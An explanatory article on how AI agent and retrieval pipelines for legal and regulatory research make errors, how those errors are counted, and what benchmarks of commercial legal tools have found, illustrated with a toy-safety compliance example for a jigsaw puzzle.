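# Reliability of AI agent pipelines that produce regulatory and safety guidance

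## What these pipelines do and how their errors are counted

An agent pipeline is a chain of language-model steps that plan how to answer a question, search for material, read it, take notes and write a report, using tools such as search engines. In regulatory work, the question is usually about what the law requires, and the product is a compliance memo, a set of safety instructions or a draft rule. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems for anti-money-laundering checks, data protection and monitoring regulatory change.

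Liu and colleagues also explain that developers add these components because a language model alone misses amendments made after its training, can cite legal authorities that do not exist, and gives readers no way to trace its statements to a source. The basic remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and the model then answers from them instead of from what it learned in training. A deep research system runs many searches and returns a long report with citations. Either can still produce a legal hallucination, which is a statement about the law that is false or that the cited source does not support.

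### From a request to a report

Suppose a small publisher wants to sell a 600-piece jigsaw puzzle for ten-year-olds in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and asks which toy-safety rules apply. *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a legal research system for Chinese law. The system has a database of 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases, and it can also search the web and read documents that the user uploads. The puzzle question would need a different database but would go through the same stages.

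First, a planner identifies the main legal issues and splits the request into three to five subtasks, each with its own focus and a note on whether to search legal databases, the web or both. The puzzle would split naturally into one subtask per jurisdiction. The software then checks the plan against a fixed format and repairs it if, for example, a subtask has no clear objective. If the repair fails, the system falls back on three stock subtasks: compile the legal authorities, find relevant cases and analyse practical risks. These checks cover the plan's form, so a plan that omitted Northern Ireland would still pass.

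The executors then work on the subtasks in parallel. Each one searches the databases or the web and summarizes the key findings from the retrieved passages, with citations. LawCompass has a model rewrite the user's question in legal vocabulary, adding three to five related concepts. It then searches with both versions, to keep what the user asked for and also find provisions that use terms a layperson would not. It runs each version as a keyword search and as a vector search, which looks for passages with similar meaning even where the words differ. The system then sorts the results by legal authority, placing national laws above lower-ranking rules.

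A synthesis agent writes the report. It collects the summaries and their source materials, removes duplicates and fills in a six-part template that ends with a liability disclaimer. Every source has a tag, such as "statute 1" or "web 1", and the agent is instructed to cite only tags from the list. A reader can click a tag to see the original passage. The tags make an invented source fairly easy to catch, but they help much less when the report misdescribes a real source, because the tag still works.

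A sample report in Cheng and colleagues' paper answers a worker who asks how much compensation a dismissed employee can get. The general amount, "N", is years of service times monthly wage, and an unlawful dismissal generally doubles it. An extra month's pay, "N+1", is due only for certain no-fault dismissals made without 30 days' written notice, and a cap may limit what high earners receive. Nearly all the useful information in the answer is in these conditions. If the executor's summary leaves out the cap, the synthesis agent has to use the raw material to notice the omission, or a high earner may be told the wrong amount.

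Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe another common arrangement, in which a searcher compresses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. A sentence in the report may therefore rest on a note about a summary of a page, and they compare the process to a game of telephone. Other designs run in a loop, such as the one in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026). Reader agents extract information, an aggregator writes a "mini-report" for each task, and the orchestrator either issues new tasks or calls the writer. The orchestrator ends the search when it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches a preset limit on computing resources. The finished report may not show which of these ended the search, though a publisher would want to know.

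### The kinds of legal source

Lawyers divide the sources an executor finds into primary and secondary. Primary sources are the law itself, as laid down by a legislature, court or other public authority. Secondary sources, such as a law-firm note or a trade website's summary, explain or restate the law. According to the library guide *Law Library Stacks*, they may influence a decision but lack binding authority.

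In American toy law, one answer can depend on a statute, a regulation and a technical standard. The statute (a law that a legislature passes) is section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which made the standard, ASTM F963, mandatory for children's toys. The regulation (in American usage, a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute) is 16 C.F.R. part 1250, which identifies the version of the standard that applies and excludes parts of it. For example, the regulation does not make the standard's flammability section mandatory, so a pipeline that read only the standard would report a duty that the regulation does not impose.

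Official guidance is an authority's published view of what a rule requires. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a page explaining the toy standard section by section, where it warns that the summaries may miss nuances and that firms should not rely on them alone. The warning is fair, because the page gives inconsistent figures for the minimum average thickness of certain plastic film. It lists 0.00150 inches, with 0.03175 millimetres as the metric equivalent, but 0.00150 inches is 0.0381 millimetres. At least one figure is wrong, and a reader has to open the standard to find the correct value.

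The legal force of guidance varies. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), guidance represents the agency's current thinking and in general binds neither the agency nor the public, according to the FDA's *Guidances* page. However, under the agency's procedural rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), FDA employees may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence", so a company that ignores it takes a risk even if it breaks no law.

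Human researchers normally start with commentary. Librarians at Brooklyn Law School note that many researchers recommend this because secondary sources are easier to understand and point to the primary law. Problems arise when a pipeline stops at the commentary and doesn't go on to read the law itself.

Even with the right kind of source, the answer for the puzzle depends on exactly where, when, who and what the question is about. A question about the United Kingdom needs two answers, because the British government's guidance on the *Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011* (2025) covers only Great Britain and refers firms that sell in Northern Ireland to a separate document. The two sets of rules may diverge further. According to Business Wales' *Toys safety regulations*, a notice to firms, the EU's new toy regulation will apply in Northern Ireland, while the government is still reviewing the rules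 for Great Britain.

The date matters as much. That EU regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but according to the European Commission it does not apply until 1 August 2030. Until then the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 governs. (Unlike an American regulation, an EU regulation is itself legislation. It binds directly, whereas a directive takes effect through national laws.) In the United States, the edition of the standard that applies depends on when the toy was made. A puzzle made in 2019 must meet the 2017 edition, and one made today must meet the 2023 edition. For the same reason, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for legal research agents, puts an explicit "as of" date on questions whose answers may change.

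A company's duties depend on how the law defines its role. The EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, counts anyone who has a toy made and markets it under their own name as a "manufacturer". Our publisher is therefore the manufacturer if its own brand is on the box, and it has to draw up the technical documentation, even though it may think of itself as an importer because the factory is abroad.

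Exceptions can decide whether the rules apply at all. Annex I of the EU regulation lists puzzles with more than 500 pieces among the products that are not toys, but the CPSC's list of exclusions doesn't mention puzzles. So from August 2030, a 600-piece puzzle will apparently be a toy in the US but not in the EU. The American requirements also depend on age. The standard covers toys for children under 14, but the CPSC requires third-party testing and a certificate only for products intended primarily for children of 12 or younger, so a puzzle for thirteen-year-olds is covered by the standard but needs neither.

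### The kinds of error

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, sort the errors of legal agents into 27 types. Four broader kinds are enough for most purposes.

Fabrication means citing a law, case, study or web address that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that cites Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles. For the puzzle, citing "Annex I, Part III" of the EU toy regulation would be fabrication, since that annex ends with Part II.

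Misstatement means describing a real source wrongly, which includes leaving out an exception. Websites written for people also misstate sources, and pipelines read those websites. CECheck's *Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, a web page for firms, gives the regulation's date of application as 1 January 2026, which is four and a half years too early. It also places the definition of a toy in Article 3(1), but the wording it quotes comes from Article 2(1). The wrong date could cost a company a good deal of money, while the wrong article number is harmless to most readers, yet a simple count of misstatements would treat the two errors as equal.

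Omission means failing to report a rule that applies. A memo on the American puzzle could describe the toy standard perfectly and contain no false statements, yet omit the separate federal requirement for a permanent tracking label on children's products.

Wrong application means stating the rule correctly but applying it to facts it doesn't fit. The EU exclusion covers puzzles with *more than* 500 pieces, so an agent that quotes those words and then exempts a puzzle with exactly 500 pieces has made this mistake.

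These kinds of error overlap more in published tests than they do here. Zhou and colleagues use one type for both a real source that the agent describes inaccurately and a real source that does not fit the case, which merges misstatement with wrong application. They count a missing exception only when it would change the outcome. Some of their types cover errors in the process, such as misreading a case date of 2018 as 2008 in a search result. Error rates for the same answers can therefore differ between two studies even if neither miscounted. The term "hallucination rate" is especially easy to misread because its usual definition excludes omissions.

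### Precision, recall and F1

Omissions need their own measure, as surveys of law across jurisdictions show. Suppose a company asks which of ten states restrict a certain chemical in toys, and five do. A pipeline reports four states, and three of those are right, so it wrongly includes one state and misses two.

Precision is the share of reported findings that are right: 3 out of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of true findings that the pipeline reported: 3 out of 5, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one:

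F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 67%

The pipeline can also be scored on accuracy, the share of states it classified correctly. Of the ten states, it wrongly named one and missed two, so its accuracy was 70%.

A pipeline that lists all ten states has perfect recall and 50% precision, and its F1 score is also 67%. A company that follows the first answer sells toys unlawfully in two states. One that follows the second breaks no law but spends money on compliance in five states that don't require it. Using F1 means weighting these two failures equally, which is usually the wrong choice in safety work. Precision and recall are therefore more useful reported separately than combined into one score.

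Precision and recall also describe the search step, where precision is the share of fetched passages that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant passages that the system fetched. Cheng and colleagues search with two versions of each query to balance the two. High recall in the search step does not guarantee high recall in the final answer, because a pipeline can fetch the statutes of all five states and still report only three.

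### The unit of counting

Studies use different denominators to calculate error rates. For example, ten reports might each answer five questions, with four claims per answer and two citations per claim. Suppose ten of the 200 claims are wrong, and each wrong claim has one citation that does not support it. The error rate then depends on whether a study counts reports, answers, claims or citations. The rates for reports and answers also depend on how the wrong claims are distributed among them.

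| Unit | Total | Error rate if each report has one wrong claim | Error rate if one report has all ten, two per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 400 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Claim | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| Question | 50 | 20% | 10% |
| Report | 10 | 100% | 10% |

The same ten mistakes can produce an error rate of 2.5% or 100%, depending on how they are counted. If every claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability is about 64% for 20 claims with *p* at 5%, and about 63% for 100 claims with *p* at 1%. This is why long reports look bad on a per-report count even when the individual sentences are good. But real errors are rarely independent. A pipeline that gets the definition of "manufacturer" wrong will probably repeat the mistake on every page that uses it, so converting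 a per-claim rate into a per-report rate requires knowing how the errors cluster.

Zhou and colleagues deal with part of this by reporting two numbers. Their "hallucination frequency" is the share of runs with at least one error. Their "hallucination density" is the share of possible error types that appear in a run, averaged over all runs. If 20 types are possible, a run with one type of error and a run with ten both count fully towards the frequency, but their densities are 5% and 50%. Both numbers cover the agent's whole working record, including intermediate steps, so they can include mistakes that never reached the reader. Neither measures how often the same type of error recurs within a run.

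Partial credit widens the gap again. Drozdov and colleagues give each question a list of criteria worth one, two or three points, and a model judge (a language model used as a grader) marks each as met or not. If a question has criteria worth 3, 2, 2 and 1, an answer that misses only the last one earns 7 points out of 8, or 87.5%, on their "weighted pass" measure. The same answer scores zero on their stricter "all-pass" measure, which requires an answer to meet every criterion and pass a source check, so a complete answer with one invalid link also fails. A lawyer who has to sign the memo will care more about the all-pass score, though someone who wants a first draft to correct might reasonably prefer the weighted one.

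The usual measure for deep research systems is citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Hirsch and colleagues explain that an evaluator decides whether each sentence in the report needs a citation and, if so, checks whether the cited sources support it. If the report omits a rule, there is no sentence to check, so the omission cannot lower the score. The evaluator also checks each sentence against its source, not against the law. CECheck gives the wrong date for when the EU toy regulation starts to apply, but a report that repeats this date and cites CECheck gets full marks for that sentence.

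## Answers from a model's memory and answers from retrieved legal text

When asked which safety rules apply to a jigsaw puzzle, a language model without a search tool will often answer with section numbers it has not looked up. A model writes by repeatedly picking a next token (a word or part of a word) that is likely given its training text. If that text repeats a fact often enough, the likely continuation is usually true. If the text mentions a rule once or never, the model still produces a likely continuation, which in legal writing tends to look like a citation even when it is wrong.

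*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) cites a mathematical result by Kalai and Vempala showing that a model must produce falsehoods at least some of the time if it gives every possible token some probability. The result does not establish how often this happens, which depends heavily on the question.

Training text also ends at a certain date. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an overview of published studies in a web journal, describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, after o3's training text ended in May 2024.

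### What models remembered of case law in 2023

Dahl and colleagues ran the first large test of how well language models recall the law from memory. They tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and wrote fourteen kinds of question about them, ranging from which court decided a case to what its central holding was. They ran more than 800,000 queries.

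The researchers could check answers to nine kinds of question against a database. The other five had no ready answer key, so they asked the model the same question twice, with its randomness turned up, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a model that repeats the same mistake passes the check, so this method gives only a minimum error rate.

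On the questions with a known answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. GPT-4 did worse on cases from lower courts. When asked which court had decided a case, it made no errors on Supreme Court cases, where the form of the citation reveals the answer, but was wrong on 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. When asked for the central holding, it contradicted itself on 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases. For most of the models, errors fell sharply among the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions, and were most common for the oldest and newest decisions.

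All of these questions concerned American case law, so the percentages do not carry over to statutes or regulations, but models probably still make more errors on more obscure law. A technical rule on toys is more like an obscure district court decision than a famous Supreme Court case, and it changes more often than either. According to LLRX, Curran and colleagues found that hallucination rates also vary by place. When they gave 2024 models the same legal scenarios set in different cities, the rates were 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

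Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as requests for details of a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, or for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the imaginary dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, and gave a year for the imaginary overruling 53% of the time. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted almost none, but often because it denied that the real case or judge existed, which the scoring treated as a success. People who ask about compliance can easily make the same kind of mistake. For example, a publisher who asks what the new EU toy regulation requires for a 600-piece puzzle has assumed that the regulation covers it.

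The models were also overconfident. The researchers asked each question ten more times and used the agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2 and 19 for GPT-4, so the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence was most informative. (LLRX's overview reports that confidence and accuracy had no correlation at all, which is stronger than what the paper found.)

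### How retrieval works, and where it fails on legal text

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval-augmented generation to an open-book exam. The software splits the documents into passages, indexes them, ranks them against the question and passes the highest-ranked ones to the model, which writes the answer. Each step can go wrong in ways specific to law.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software cuts long documents into passages. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) cuts the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code into passages of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 120. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) splits a handbook on criminal charges in the Australian state of Victoria at its headings, then divides any section longer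 than 512 tokens into smaller passages.

Neither method keeps a rule together with an exception stated elsewhere. The EU toy regulation defines a toy in Article 2(1) but excludes large puzzles in Annex I, so a passage with the definition will not contain the exclusion. Articles in the civil code are often so short that one passage covers several of them, whether or not they are all relevant. Das and colleagues think this is probably why only 24% to 35% of the passages retrieved from the code supported any part of the reference answer, compared with 54% to 77% for the GDPR.

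A keyword index records which words occur in which passages. The standard scoring formula, BM25, favours passages that use the query's words often and gives more weight to rare words. A vector index uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods measure how closely a passage resembles the query, which doesn't show whether the rule in it applies. The 2017 and 2023 editions of the American toy standard would probably score almost the same for any question about puzzles, though only one of them governs a given puzzle. The index therefore needs separate fields for date, jurisdiction and legal status, and the software has to use them.

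The model receives only the highest-ranked passages. Das and colleagues gave it ten, so it would not have received a decisive exception ranked eleventh. Ranking passages well can also require part of the legal analysis that the system is supposed to do afterwards. Magesh and colleagues asked one commercial tool whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the relevant issue was negligence.

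The evidence on which kind of search ranks legal text better looks contradictory. On the GDPR, keyword search retrieved passages covering 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for vector search. Butler and Butler tested only vector search. A specialized legal embedding model retrieved the right passage for 86% of their 100 questions, compared with 52% and 53% for general models from OpenAI and Google.

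The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. GPT-4 generated Das and colleagues' questions from the legal texts, so the questions probably share the texts' vocabulary, which helps keyword search. Butler and Butler worded theirs as differently from the passages as they could. Real users ask both kinds of question, which is a reason to run both kinds of search, as LawCompass does. The size of the specialized model's lead needs outside confirmation, because Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, makes that model. In Das and colleagues' French results, keyword search covered 65% of the reference answers in the runs with two of the models and about 91% in the runs with the other two. This is a problem because the choice of model should not affect what the search retrieves.

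Even with the retrieved passages, a model can misread them or fall back on memory. Butler and Butler combined each embedding model with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best retrieval but only 82% with the worst, so GPT-5.2 filled gaps from memory when retrieval was poor. For Gemini, this figure stayed between 92% and 96%, but the share of correct answers fell from 95% to 75%. Its typical failure was apparently an answer that followed the wrong passages faithfully. Checking answers against their sources would therefore catch GPT-5.2's kind of error but miss Gemini's.

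Some measures overstate the errors made at this step. Das and colleagues' benchmark counts about half of the claims in GPT-5's answers on the GDPR as incorrect, although relevant passages support nearly all of these claims. Das and colleagues conclude that models tend to misinterpret or over-generalize relevant text. However, their scoring counts any claim missing from the reference answer as incorrect, even if it is true. GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer, so many of the claims marked incorrect were probably extra details that the question didn't ask for.

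### The Stanford test of commercial tools

By early 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research were marketing retrieval as a fix for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations to "nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for these claims. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, set out to test them.

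The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any, so they could not later select the ones the products answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4 without retrieval on these questions. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades in 85% of cases.

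Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and properly supported, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave correct information without a citation. The definition of hallucination behind LexisNexis's slogan was much narrower and covered only whether a link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would pass that test. Their own definition mostly leaves out omissions, because they graded partly correct answers as correct.

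| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so all three products did better than a model working from memory. (The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100 for every product, and the paper's introduction gives Westlaw's accuracy as 42%.)

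Ask Practical Law AI appears to tie with Lexis+ AI on hallucination, mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not statutes or cases. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for both Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and their length alone made them more likely to fail when hallucinations are counted per answer.

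### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). A blog quoted there notes that the vendors did not publish their data, so outsiders cannot compare it with the Stanford results. LexisNexis restated its promise more narrowly, claiming only that all linked citations were free of hallucination.

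The products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterward and another product, Protégé, in January 2025. Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August 2025. The figures of 17% to 33% describe software that customers no longer use in that form, so quoting them as current rates is a mistake, though a common one.

Newer versions have not ended the problem. In April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Farris* on a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The authorities in it were real, but it contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief cannot give an error rate, and independent tests of the current Lexis and Westlaw products on single questions are hard to find. (On fifty-state surveys, which are a harder task, Afane, Ouyang and Hariri (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal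 RAG*, measured an accuracy of 58% for Westlaw AI and 64% for Lexis+ AI.)

The researchers built some of their questions to be hard, and they say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The study therefore doesn't show that a law firm should expect errors in a third of its Westlaw answers. The results still count against the tools' marketing, which made no exception for hard questions, and lawyers do little research on questions with easy answers. Forty of the questions also came word for word from existing collections, and the tools hallucinated on general research questions as well as on the trickier kinds.

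### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent comparison of products is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025, the company put 200 questions on American law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%.

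So a general model with search had caught up with these specialist tools on accuracy. The specialist tools still scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources, except on questions about the latest developments, where ChatGPT's access to the open web helped. The general model's accuracy probably depends heavily on search. In a late 2024 trial with 127 law students, summarized by LLRX, students using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Work done with Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

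Vals AI also reports that the products outscored practising lawyers, with 74% to 78% against the lawyers' 69%. These scores weight accuracy at 50%, sources at 40% and presentation at 10%, so the lawyers' 69% is not comparable with the products' 80% for accuracy, although LLRX compares the two. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% for accuracy does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers tended to write short answers that missed some elements of the reference answers, but fewer of their answers scored zero than the products' did.

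The conditions also favored the products somewhat. The questions came with a note on which jurisdiction to search, which removes one of the harder steps. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. LexisNexis and Westlaw do not appear in the published comparison.

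Working lawyers can judge answers more harshly. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced public defenders asked 100 questions of Google's NotebookLM, which could search a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of the answers. This figure is not comparable with a hallucination rate because it includes answers that were incomplete, rambled or missed a legal nuance, but it may be closer to what a user cares about.

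The most detailed recent figures come from *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a follow-up to the GDPR benchmark. It measures how often models make claims that neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer supports. With keyword search, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims on the GDPR were unsupported, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim. With 18 claims per answer, independent errors would have affected about 24% of answers, so the errors clustered only slightly. On the civil code, where GPT-5's answers were shorter, 8% contained an unsupported claim.

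Then a legal expert wrote 142 new questions, and GPT-5 with keyword search did worse. 23% of its answers on the GDPR and 34% on the civil code contained an unsupported claim, compared with 4% and 8% for the older GPT-4 with vector search. The small Llama model roughly kept its place near the bottom, but the top system changed, although Das and colleagues say that the ranking held up. Answer length explains little of the reversal, since both systems averaged between three and five claims per answer. The first set of results would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a system for the second set of questions.

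The software that labelled the claims is another reason for caution. When Das and colleagues compared its labels with an expert's, only about one in 38 of the claims it flagged as contradicting the GDPR did. The follow-up's "strict" error rates count only claims flagged this way, so they are close to useless, as is its finding that GPT-5 contradicts the law less often than GPT-4. The labels for merely unsupported claims were more accurate, though still far from perfect.

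The newer tests suggest that a strong model with good retrieval can answer most single questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached 95% and 93% on Butler and Butler's questions in March 2026. But the answers to those questions were all in one handbook on one state's criminal law, and GPT-5.2 graded the responses. To answer a compliance question, a pipeline usually has to find the right source itself.

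### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval helps most with fabrication, because the model has real documents to cite, but it does not eliminate the problem. In the Stanford test, Westlaw cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, apparently drawing on an old court decision on the subject. Retrieval can also keep answers up to date if someone maintains the database and marks what is no longer law.

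Retrieval's effect on false-premise questions is less clear. All three commercial products rarely accepted false premises in 2024, and agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any product's hallucinations. But GPT-4 without retrieval also handled those questions well, so better models or easier questions may explain the result. In Das and colleagues' follow-up, 23% to 39% of GPT-5's answers to the legal expert's false-premise questions still contained an unsupported claim, depending on the search method and the body of law. One question in their benchmark asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems explained how to comply with it.

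Misstatement and wrong application are the errors most likely to remain after retrieval. Magesh and colleagues traced the likely causes of each hallucinated answer, allowing more than one cause per answer. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning, often about relevant documents, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

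Citing legal authority that did not apply contributed to between 23% and 38% of each product's hallucinations. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Ask Practical Law AI applied a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and one has "Overturning of Roe" in its title. The links lead to real documents on the right subject, so a reader has to read them to discover the mistake.

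Westlaw sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, so readers had no citation to check. The software may have written the sentence first, then removed any citation with a warning flag but kept the sentence.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. A claim would pass only if its source has authority for it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of proceedings. If a model answers a question about a puzzle sold in Belfast by perfectly quoting retrieved British guidance on toys, the answer would fail because the guidance covers only Great Britain, not Northern Ireland.

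These tests measure omissions less than any other kind of error, and retrieval can add to them. In Das and colleagues' benchmark, keyword search retrieved passages covering 86% of the points in the reference answers on the GDPR, and GPT-5's answers included 78%. Most of the missing points were not in the retrieved passages, so telling the model to read those passages more carefully would not have recovered them.

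## Surveys of the law across many jurisdictions

A toy company that sells across the United States may need to know which states restrict a certain chemical. Lawyers call this kind of research a statutory survey. It collects every provision on one legal issue, usually in a table with a row for each state. A survey is harder to check than a single answer, because a state whose rule the researcher missed looks the same in the table as a state with no rule.

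A thorough survey also takes about three months to produce by hand, according to an estimate cited in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025). The two large American legal publishers now sell faster tools. According to Afane and colleagues, LexisNexis advertises fifty-state surveys "in minutes", and Thomson Reuters promises that Westlaw's tool will "save hours or even days".

### LaborBench

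To test a tool that surveys state law, researchers need correct answers for all fifty states, and few fields of law have them. Unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, is an exception. A federal framework makes every state deal with the same basic issues, but each state writes its own rules. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling these rules into 200 pages of comparison tables. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into a benchmark called LaborBench.

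One of the tables lists the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. LaborBench counts "yes" as correct for Alaska, which is in that table, and "no" as correct for Alabama, which is not. If the lawyers overlooked a state, the benchmark marks a tool wrong for finding that state's rule. Afane and colleagues used 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions, which fall into 40 types.

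Hariri and Ho first tried ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Retrieval raised average accuracy from 54% to 66%. It raised recall from 52% to 81% but precision only from 45% to 57%, so the models found more of the real provisions but still reported many that weren't there.

The errors came mainly from how the models used the retrieved text, rather than from poor search. In the 30 outputs that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the five retrieved sections included the right provision 93% of the time, but the models cited it in only 73% of cases. When they did cite it, their answer was correct only 79% of the time. In one case, Gemini correctly read Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days but misread the almost identical federal wording as 20 weeks, so it wrongly reported a difference between two laws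 that set the same threshold.

### How STARA searches a legal code

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) at Stanford to conduct surveys of the law, and describe it in *What Is the Law?* (2025). STARA has a model examine every provision that might be relevant, one at a time, instead of giving it only a handful of top-ranked passages.

The software first splits the legal code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then merges short units and divides long ones, aiming for about 1,000 words each. In the team's experiments, provisions under 100 words often lacked enough context, and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model to handle reliably.

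Next, STARA attaches the text that each provision depends on. For example, one paragraph of the US Code consists only of a phrase about cost savings from transferring agencies "to the Corporation". An ordinary retrieval system would supply the neighbouring paragraphs, which don't explain it. STARA adds the headings, the definition of "Corporation" and the sentence's opening words from several lines earlier, which require the President to send Congress a reorganization plan. A model can then recognize the paragraph as part of a reporting duty.

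A keyword filter then cuts the number of provisions, mainly to save money. For LaborBench, the researchers wrote eight filters, each for a batch of five question types. A provision passed if it contained both a general term, such as "unemployment", and a term specific to the batch, such as "voluntary contribution". Finally, a language model compares each remaining provision with the user's criteria, classifies it as relevant or not, and generates an explanation. The 2025 paper used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, although much stronger models were already available.

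Surani and colleagues tested how much the attached context helps by having STARA list federal crimes. With the bare text, 58% of the provisions it reported were crimes. Better instructions and examples raised this to 76%, adding the opening and closing words of split sentences raised it to 96%, and adding headings, definitions and cross-references raised it to 98%. The share of provisions for which STARA correctly and completely extracted the offence, its severity and the penalty rose from 28% to 76%. So even the full system, which found nearly all the crimes, described about a quarter of them wrongly or incompletely. The extraction figure matters more to a company that needs to know what a rule requires, and not only that it exists.

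The same task shows why a deep research system is a poor substitute for reading the whole code. In early 2025, the team asked three commercial systems to list all federal crimes, ran each one three times and kept the run with the highest recall. Measured against an earlier list of 1,469 provisions, recall was 14% for Google's Gemini Deep Research, 7% for Westlaw's survey tool and 4% for OpenAI's Deep Research, compared with 99.8% for STARA. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that do not exist. The test was somewhat unfair to that tool, which is meant for comparing jurisdictions rather than listing everything in one code, but that doesn't excuse the fabricated provisions.

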